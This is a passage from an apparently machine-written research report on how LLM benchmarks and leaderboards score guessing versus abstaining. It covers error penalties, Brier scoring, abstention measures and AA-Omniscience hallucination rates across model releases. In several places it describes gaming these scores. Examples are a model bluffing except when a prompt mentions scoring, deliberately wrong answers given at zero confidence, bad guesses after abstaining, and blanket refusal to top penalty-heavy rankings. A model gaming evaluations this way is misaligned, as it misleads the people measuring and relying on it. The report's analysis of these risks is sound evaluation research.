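The type of question may also matter. SimpleQA and PopQA mostly ask for a single fact, which a model either recalls or does not. HLE and GPQA often require a chain of reasoning, and by the end of it the model has an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models express doubts in their reasoning and then drop them from the final answer, which would fit this explanation.

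None of these experiments varied the threshold, the wording and the type of question separately. A direct test would put the HLE questions into Kumaran and colleagues' format and the SimpleQA questions into Wang and colleagues'. Stubbornness that changed with the prompt would be mostly a matter of wording, while stubbornness that changed with the questions would look more like a habit tied to certain kinds of task.

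### Measuring a model's manner

A different approach is to measure a model's manner directly, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-PersonalityBench. The test covers how models communicate, not whether they are correct. It combines 30 judged personality traits into eight indexes and adds 21 measured characteristics of communication. This resembles Findeis and colleagues' approach of judging traits from the replies that models write.

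Other researchers give models a questionnaire. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a test of 18 models and concludes that researchers can measure a chatbot's personality reliably and shape it precisely. But a model that answers a questionnaire reliably may not behave reliably, and a personality that is easy to reshape is probably not a lasting trait.

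Juan Manuel Contreras (2026) tested the link between models' self-reports and their behaviour in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that vary between models, such as hedging, needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and its answers were highly consistent. Contreras derived five traits from these answers, including boldness (confident, original and opinionated) and guardedness (cautious and quick to refuse).

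The models also replied to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. Three AI judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample. If the models described themselves accurately, those that claimed to be bold should have received high ratings for boldness.

| Trait | Correlation between self-description and human ratings | Correlation between AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
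| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average of all five traits | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The models' self-descriptions barely predicted their behaviour, except partly for verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick came out slightly less guarded than average in its self-description, but far more guarded than average in people's ratings. Models that scored high on a trait when rating general statements were also no more likely than others to score high on it when choosing what to do in a described situation.

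With only 25 models, the correlation for any one trait is uncertain. For boldness, the data are compatible with anything from −0.33 to 0.47. The average is more precise, and its upper limit of 0.18 rules out a strong match overall.

The agreement between people and AI judges gives more support to the idea that the behaviour is a lasting trait. Observers could see differences in how bold or guarded the models were across a range of everyday requests. Contreras did not check whether the bold models were also right more often, so their boldness may have been justified. But models seem to have a recognisable manner, even if their self-descriptions are inaccurate.

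### Carry-over between tasks

If training teaches a general habit, rewarding guesses on one kind of question should make a model guess on other kinds too. Several experiments described earlier are relevant to this, although they were mainly designed to study something else.

Shi and colleagues found a loss of abstention that carried over from answerable to unanswerable problems, but only within mathematics. Kirichenko and colleagues found a drop in abstention in reasoning models across many fields, but they compared finished models, so something other than the reward could have caused part of the drop.

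Improvements from training can also carry over to new tasks. Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence improved calibration on unfamiliar tests too. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure, and the improvement carried over to other questions, but it seems to have weakened as they became less like the training tasks.

Zong and colleagues also report that their prompt transfers. It gave the best-targeted abstentions in 14 of the 15 combinations of models and question sets they tried. The same instructions therefore work widely, but they were present every time, so the result doesn't show that a habit learned on one task appears in another.

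A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on history questions, rewarding guesses in one copy and abstentions in the other. Researchers would then ask both copies about medicine, law and software in several wordings, without mentioning scores. A large difference on the new subjects would be good evidence of a general habit.

### How far the word "disposition" fits

GPT-5-mini's tendency to abstain is too changeable to count as a disposition, since it abstained often on SimpleQA and rarely on PopQA. GPT-4o was similarly changeable. It almost never abstained on the ordinary SimpleQA questions in 2024, but it abstained on more than half of the multiple-choice versions when Kumaran and colleagues advised it to be careful.

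The link between confidence and abstention is more stable. It appeared in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, although how confident a model had to be before it answered varied with the model and the instructions. The word "disposition" therefore fits best when it describes something narrow, such as a model's tendency to guess when someone asks a short factual question and doesn't mention errors. Boldness and guardedness may be broader traits, since people recognised them across different requests, but they concern a model's manner more than its willingness to guess.

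A narrow tendency can still matter a great deal. Kalai and colleagues point out that people rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers. Most users therefore get the model's default behaviour, which a leaderboard could change without changing what the model can do when given clear instructions.

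## Scoring rules that would reward honest uncertainty

Developers have little reason to make a model more cautious by default while the main tests don't penalise wrong answers. Researchers have suggested deducting points for errors, telling models about the penalty and scoring their stated confidence. Leaderboards based on votes could also count votes more selectively. All of these changes would give some credit for honest uncertainty, but a developer could exploit each of them to raise a model's score without making the model more honest.

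### Penalties for wrong answers

Under the penalty rule described earlier, a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% when *L* is 1, 75% when *L* is 3 and 90% when *L* is 9.

In the earlier example, a careful model gets 60 answers right out of 100, and a guesser gets 64 right and 36 wrong. The careful model has no wrong answers, so it scores 60 whatever the penalty. The guesser scores 28 when *L* is 1, −44 when it is 3 and −260 when it is 9. Even a small penalty would change the ranking, because the guesses have a 10% chance of being right and lose points on average once *L* is above one ninth.

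A tester can get the same ranking by giving partial credit for abstaining. If an error earns 0 and "I don't know" earns *L*/(1 + *L*), the threshold for answering does not change. When *L* is 3, abstaining earns 0.75, so the careful model gets 90 points and the guesser 64. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because they find the incentive easier to understand.

SimpleQA has long had a milder measure, the F-score, which Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* defines as the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of attempted questions it gets right. The careful model would score 0.75 and the guesser 0.64. But the F-score still encourages a lot of guessing, because another answer raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model at 0.75 gains from guesses with more than a 37.5% chance of being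 right, and a model at 0.20 gains from guesses with more than a 10% chance, so the threshold is lowest for the weakest models.

### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state their penalties. They call a question an "open rubric" if the model is told how errors and abstentions affect its score.

They tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a technique that reduces errors. They gave the four leading models from their SimpleQA comparison a simple check:

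1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If they don't, it says "I don't know".

When the prompt did not mention scoring, the check cut Gemini's errors from 28% of the questions to 9% and its accuracy from 71% to 61%. It cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% and its accuracy from 49% to 42%. For GPT-5, the check prevented 30 errors per hundred questions and lost about 7 correct answers, but a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

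The table gives each model's score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Net score, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

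When the scoring was stated, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including penalties of 3 and 9, where every model scored below zero without it.

The accuracy gain was only a point or two, and it came from a different technique than the original check. The prompt for that column told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues changed the last step and had each model pick the better of its two answers. The original check also raised net scores when the prompt did not mention scoring, from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. Most of the incentive to adopt the check therefore comes from penalising errors. Stating the scoring rule mainly stops accuracy tests from counting against a cautious model.

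Kalai and colleagues acknowledge an objection to their own proposal: real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that doesn't mention its scoring to the model is closer to ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes this approach with products that look up documents before answering. The researchers ask plain questions and afterwards subtract 4 points for each error, which implies a threshold of 80%. This measures how cautious a product is when nobody asks it to be, although its maker could fairly object that the questions didn't state the penalty for errors.

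Open rubrics also create a loophole, because a developer could train a model to be careful when a prompt mentions scoring, while the model still bluffs in every other conversation. To detect this, a leaderboard would need to test models both with and without the rubric in the prompt.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried open rubrics on twelve versions of four small open models, using Kalai and colleagues' wording with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Average abstention fell from 24% to 20% to 19% as the threshold rose, when it should have increased.

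Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Abstention jumped to 93%, 91% and 92%. The models were still not adjusting to the threshold, though a tester who saw only these figures might think they were responding to the penalty. Other changes of wording also had large effects. Permission to abstain, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention, and the 75% rule with a request for a short reply produced 9%.

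Moon tested whether the models ignored the threshold because they did not know how likely they were to be right. In the prompt, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models still almost completely ignored the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly.

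These models had three to eight billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues' much larger models did abstain more as the credit for abstaining rose, so size may explain part of the failure. But in Moon's exploratory tests, two models with 32 billion parameters also abstained at about the same rate regardless of the threshold.

A developer can get around the problem by applying the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. The system answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (46%, 17% and 4%), as it should. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material. When Moon set it up with one collection of trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, it answered too often at the 75% threshold and scored worse than a system that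 always abstained.

Moon concludes that a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model follows the rule. A test should also report whether the rate changes with the threshold and which questions the model answers.

### Scoring the confidence a model states

A test can also let a model answer everything and score the confidence it attaches to each answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.21 when it states 70% confidence and 0.30 when it states 100%.

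| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest figure gives the best result on average. If the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The model controls only the second term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

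Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also penalizes a model for giving its right and wrong answers the same confidence. The model described earlier, which states 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right, has a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.24. An equally accurate model that stated 100% for its right answers and 0% for its wrong ones would have a Brier score of 0, the best possible.

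On its own, though, the Brier score can reward deliberate mistakes. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability as its confidence, it earns *p*² on average, which is 0.49 at 70% and 0.01 at 10%. A model scores highest by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

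Not every proper scoring rule works when combined with a reward for correctness. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic penalty from pretraining, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would have earned about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

These scoring rules work best for short answers. "They discovered it in 1938" is either right or wrong, so one number can describe the model's confidence in it. An essay on the history of sarin might contain twenty factual claims. If each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the essay would have only a 36% chance of containing no errors. A stated confidence of 36% would be honest, but a reader couldn't use it to decide which claims to check. The model would have to give a figure for each claim, and the tester would have to check every claim. Essays also contain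 judgements about what matters, which can't be marked against an answer key.

### Who sets the penalty

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm the error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They consider net scoring's 50% confidence threshold wrong for some uses, but arguably better than the present threshold of zero.

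The choice of penalty also affects which model ranks higher. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results where the scoring was not stated, GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 27 to 22 if an error loses half a point, but Claude leads by 7 to 5 if it loses a full point. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have a commercial interest in different penalties.

Developers could also train models for whatever penalty a leaderboard used. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model with different penalties and found that the copies generally did best when the test penalty was close to the training penalty. A model tuned to a leaderboard with net scoring might therefore guess too often for use in a hospital and too rarely for settings where wrong answers do little harm, such as a pub quiz.

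Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, avoid picking a single penalty by averaging over all of them. The model gives an answer and a confidence *s*. The calculation then imagines users with every threshold from 0% to 100%, and counts the model as answering those whose threshold is no higher than *s* and abstaining for the rest. Adding up the results gives *s* for a right answer and

*s* + ln(1 − *s*)

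for a wrong one. An error at 50% confidence costs 0.19 points, one at 90% costs 1.40 and one at 99% costs 3.62. Wu and colleagues prove that honest confidence earns the most on average.

All twelve models tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, worse than if they had stated 0% confidence every time. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06, so it must have stated almost complete confidence in many wrong answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss got 75.0% right and scored 0.57.

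A few extremely confident errors can dominate such an average, so a company could protect its score by capping its model's stated confidence at 95%, even on questions as easy as the capital of France. Giving every threshold equal weight is also a choice about what users need. Wu and colleagues allow for other weights, which would suit dangerous uses better but would reopen the argument over who sets them.

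### Models that abstain too much

An error penalty can make useless caution score well. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question might top a leaderboard that used only a high penalty.

Zong and colleagues collect a model's best guess after each abstention, which allows a better measure of caution. The measure is the share of wrong answers that the model withheld minus the share of right answers that it withheld. A model that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1. A model that always abstains, never abstains or abstains at random scores about 0.

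When told simply to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5-mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones, and scored 0.35. With the full prompt, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones, and scored 0.44. A tester who looked only at the answers GPT-5-mini gave would have preferred the simpler instruction, because 22% of the answers given under it were wrong, compared with 36% under the full prompt.

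A model could game this measure too, by deliberately guessing badly after abstaining, which would make the abstention look justified. Testers could guard against this by asking the same questions in a separate conversation that forbids abstaining, as Moon does, and comparing the answers.

### Grading hedged prose

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and abstained don't account for hedges such as "I would guess…". A grader could translate these phrases into numbers, such as 75% for "probably", and then apply the Brier score. But readers may take "probably" to mean anything from slightly likely to nearly certain. If the translations were fixed, a developer could also train a model to use phrases that score as cautious but sound confident. Having people rate how sure each answer sounds would be safer but cost more.

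Even recognising an abstention can be difficult. In Moon's tests with the plain rule, the models abstained in the first sentence of about 13% of replies. An AI grader classified another 8% of replies as abstentions. A program that looked for set phrases in the first sentence missed almost all the abstentions from three of the four model families. On a random sample, the AI grader matched carefully checked labels 97% of the time, and the program matched them 84%.

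For longer answers, a grader can check each factual claim against sources. Chen and colleagues measured errors this way, but they found partial credit risky as a training reward. A model trained on a graded score for factual claims did 22.8% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with a 1.4% drop under their own all-or-nothing reward. They attribute the larger drop to the graded score's sensitivity to style and to mistakes in the checking. But vague sentences would pass the all-or-nothing rule, just as "I don't know" does.

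A leaderboard for long answers would have to reward useful correct claims as well as penalise false ones. It could also penalise a hedged error less than an unhedged one, which is how Fein and colleagues expect a good reward model to rank them. Nobody has yet shown that a grader applying these rules would be hard to fool.

### Changing how votes count

Arena's style corrections adjust the ranking after people vote. A stricter reform would be to check both replies for false claims before counting a vote, and discard the vote if the winning reply contained more of them than the losing one.

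The case for scoring rules that reward honest uncertainty is that people often miss errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 conversations, in which 12 responses contained factual claims and 9 of those responses had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. But the rules might help only in some conversations, since most of those in the sample were about recommendations, feelings or opinions and contained little to check.

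Discarding votes for false answers would also do little to reward humility. Suppose one model falsely says that German chemists discovered sarin in 1944, another says that it doesn't know, and the voter picks the first. Discarding the vote stops the false answer from winning, but the honest model gains nothing. It would gain only if the leaderboard gave it the win, and then the ranking would no longer record what people prefer. The leaderboard would also need a better checker than the AI judge in Findeis and colleagues' study, which was poor at telling which reply was more correct.

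Expert voters could spot more of the errors themselves. *SciArena* (2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers based on scientific literature. In the first stage, a second expert from a similar field judged each example. Experts also judged some examples again at least two weeks later, and their preferences were stable. This suggests that they were not voting arbitrarily, though it doesn't prove that they were right.

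How far experts would change a general ranking is less clear. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on models that can search the web, compared ordinary voters with three experts on 100 examples. Excluding ties, the two groups agreed 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Experts might therefore have reversed about a third of the decisive votes, though some of that disagreement would be a matter of taste. Expertise is also narrow. One user in the check of 50 conversations, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up, but might have missed a false claim about medicine.

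An easier reform is to remove careless votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a voting site that ran for four days, at a conference in San Francisco and online. It counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and it excluded browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 counted. The organisers also included 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of them.

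These checks would not detect a voter who reads carefully but trusts a confident error. A site could go further by mixing in factual questions with known answers, telling voters afterwards which reply was right, and giving more weight to the votes of people who choose well. In Zhou and colleagues' game about capital cities, people who got such feedback learned to use a model's hedges. But voters who knew the site was checking them might vote differently from ordinary users.

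### Training with similar rewards

Developers can use these rules to train models without waiting for a leaderboard to adopt them. When Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to a binary reward, calibration error on the kind of question used in training fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%.

Teaching a model to follow a stated penalty has proved harder. Moon trained a small model on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds fixed this. But both versions answered more than 90% of the questions at a 75% threshold when the prompt asked for a reply of a few words, so their caution still depended on the prompt's wording.

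## Whether models changed when a leaderboard penalised errors

On 16 November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test whose main score drops by a point for every wrong answer. The launch is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on scoring. If a penalty on a prominent leaderboard changes how companies build models, later models should guess less. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), made the familiar argument that grading without penalties encourages guessing. Artificial Analysis also published 600 of the 6,000 questions to help companies make their models more reliable.

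### The test and its first results

For the *AA-Omniscience* test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. They then removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. For one of the remaining questions, models must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer without web search. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state the penalty.

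A second language model sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). In these terms, the net score and the hallucination rate are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Some hedged answers count as abstentions. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it doesn't know, but that the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must mark this reply as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer.

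Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, although it got only 36% of the questions right. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, got 39% right but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 31 for Claude. Its net score was about −10. A model that abstained every time would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error.

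### Three companies' models to November 2026

The table follows models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For every model except GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis published at least two of the figures, and the rest follow from the formulas. For Astra, only the net score was published, and the other entries are upper limits. The November 2026 figures are based on a revised set of questions.

| Model | Leaderboard date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
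|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | March 2026 | 41% | 49% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | March 2026 | 38% | 32% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | March 2026 | 44% | 45% | 80% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 65% at most | 21% at most | about 60% at most | 44 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
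| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 46% | 32% | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 46% | 33% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 61% | 24% | 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2026 | 39% | 53% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
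| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Google's models changed the most. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro with almost the same accuracy, but the newer model gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions because it guessed much less. By November, according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right, and must have abstained or given a partly correct answer on about half of them or more.

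Hallucination rates have not moved steadily in one direction across Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as Opus 4.6 and made far fewer errors, much like Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the hallucination rate then rose. It was 62% for Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for August, and about 69% for Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reversed this rise. It came second in November with a net score of 48 and an accuracy of at most 66%, which together imply a hallucination rate of about 53% or less.

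GPT-5.1 had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, but the leaderboard can't have caused the drop, because OpenAI released GPT-5.1 a few days before the test appeared. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 then went back to guessing on most questions they couldn't answer. The rate fell again with GPT-6 Astra, which led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in early September although it was not among the three most accurate models there. Astra also abstained far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic questions, so its caution is not limited to *AA-Omniscience*.

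xAI's models moved in the same direction as Google's. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64%. In late April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave two versions of Grok 4.20 rates of 22% and 17%, the lowest of any models tested. The more cautious version can't have got more than about 32% of the questions right, whereas Grok 4 had managed 41%. xAI may have given up some right answers for caution, or Grok 4.20 may simply have known less.

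### Carbon's caution against Fable's knowledge

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also got more wrong and ranked lower. Out of every hundred questions, Fable got about 68 right and 22 wrong, and left about 10 unanswered or partly answered. Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and left about 37 unanswered or partly answered.

How these two models rank depends on the size of the penalty. With no penalty, Fable would lead by nine points, but with the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable would score about 57 and Carbon about 56. A user who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer Fable, while one who can't would be better off with Carbon.

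### The test's weight in the Intelligence Index

Far more people see a company's place on the main index than its score on one test. AA-Omniscience joined the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in January 2026 and has remained in it, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The weights of the test's two components have changed since then.

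| Index version | Weight of accuracy | Weight of avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1 (from September 2026) | 10% | 5% |

The January weights come from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Since then, the index has put more weight on knowing the answer and less on not guessing.

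The hallucination component was still large enough to affect the order at the top. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index in June, it reported that GPT-5.5 scored 55, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8, the best model then available. If GPT-5.5 had cut its hallucination rate from 86% to the 36% of Opus 4.7 without losing any right answers, it would have gained two points and taken the lead. Scores were also close in July, when the top three models came from three companies and were three points apart (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

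Under the present weights, the test adds this many points to a model's index score:

10*A* + 5(1 − *H*)

Here *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both as fractions. Carbon earns about 10.3 points and Fable about 8.4. A model that never answered would earn 5. Under the January weights, such a model would have earned 6.25 points from this test, more than GPT-5.2's 4.0. In mid-September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It is a very small model and had probably declined to answer almost everything.

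The formula would also slightly lower Fable's score if it learned the answer to one of the ten questions per hundred that it leaves unanswered. Its accuracy would rise by one percentage point, which would add 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22 in 32 to 22 in 31, which would subtract about 0.11. Replacing one of its errors with "I don't know" would add about 0.16. A company looking only at the index would therefore have more reason to make Fable cautious than to fill those gaps in its knowledge.

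A high hallucination rate can also hurt a model's launch publicity. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the model's 86% hallucination rate alongside its accuracy, which was the highest on the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* repeated Artificial Analysis's comparison with rival models and called hallucinations the model's weak spot.

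Companies could have trained for the test using the 600 published questions and the published prompt, but scores alone can't show whether any did. Artificial Analysis removed those questions in October 2026 and released a new public sample. At that point, 86 models scored almost the same on the new public questions as on the private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its maker has probably trained on them.

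### Other explanations for the changes

A model's hallucination rate can change even if its tendency to guess stays the same. Suppose a model gets 40 questions out of 100 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 50%, because it answered wrongly on 30 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had abstained on, it makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%. If it instead learns the answers to 20 questions it had been getting wrong, the rate falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%.

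This makes the rise at Anthropic hard to interpret. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, right answers went up by about 15 per hundred questions and wrong ones by only about 4. Opus 5 may guess more often, or it may mostly have learned the answers to questions that Opus 4.7 declined to answer. Comparing models with equal accuracy avoids most of this problem, so the falls from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 are the best evidence that companies changed how their models behave.

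The October revision probably had little effect on hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, mainly by dropping questions that most models now got right, and also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy and net score but doesn't change its hallucination rate, because the formula for that rate doesn't include correct answers. Between the two versions, Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46, and its hallucination rate fell from about 73% to 69%, a drop that rounding could explain. The revision would need to have affected Carbon very differently to account for its rate of 11%.

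Artificial Analysis has also changed the grader twice, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August 2026, to GPT-5.6 Luna. It said that the August update, which covered several tests, raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5 got 39% right with a hallucination rate of 81% in the original paper, and 41% right with a rate of 82% on the March leaderboard, so testing conditions were fairly stable over those months.

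The reasoning setting can make a much bigger difference. GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 61% on its medium setting and 80% on its highest. Part of the apparent jump from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 may therefore come from comparing different settings. But more reasoning doesn't always lead to more guessing, since GPT-5.1's rate was 90% without reasoning and 51% with a lot of it.

Companies also had reasons to reduce errors before this leaderboard existed. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku already had a hallucination rate of 26% when the test came out, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure. Kalai and colleagues had published their argument against binary grading two months before the launch. A company that changed its training in response to that argument would have produced the same fall in errors as one that wanted to rank higher on the index.

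### Dates that would show the leaderboard was the cause

The dates when companies trained their models could help to separate these explanations. Release dates are less useful, because a model released a few weeks after the test had probably finished most of its training beforehand. The leaderboard explanation would be convincing if several companies' rates were steady until November 2025, fell in the first models they trained afterwards, and fell again after January 2026, when the test began to count towards the index.

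Some of the evidence fits this pattern. By late April, the leaderboard included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7, all with much lower rates than the models before them. Z.ai's rate fell from 90% with GLM-4.7 to 34% with GLM-5. Xiaomi's February 2026 update to MiMo-V2-Flash cut the model's rate from 91% to 48%, while its accuracy fell from 25% to 20%.

But other companies' rates rose or stayed high on the same leaderboard. The Chinese company MiniMax went from 67% with M2.1 to 89% with M2.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 87% in March, and GPT-5.5 was barely lower in April. So the penalty did not force every company to make its models more cautious within a few months. It may have influenced Google and xAI, but the timing of their changes would look the same if they had acted for unrelated reasons.

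Abstention's weight in the index fell from 6.25% to 4% in June, then rose to 5% in September. Companies following the index closely should have put less effort into abstention after the first change and a little more after the second. But the changes were probably too small, and too close together, to show up in models that take months to develop.

A larger change would be more informative, such as Artificial Analysis dropping the hallucination component from its index but still publishing the hallucination rate. If the rates at several companies climbed back over the next two generations of models, while the companies' written policies stayed the same, the change to the index would be the most likely cause. The evidence would be stronger if rates rose first at the companies that had advertised their place on the index. An opposite test would add a penalty to a leaderboard that has none,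 such as HLE-Diamond, with the date announced in advance, and compare abstention there with abstention on a private test that no company knew about.
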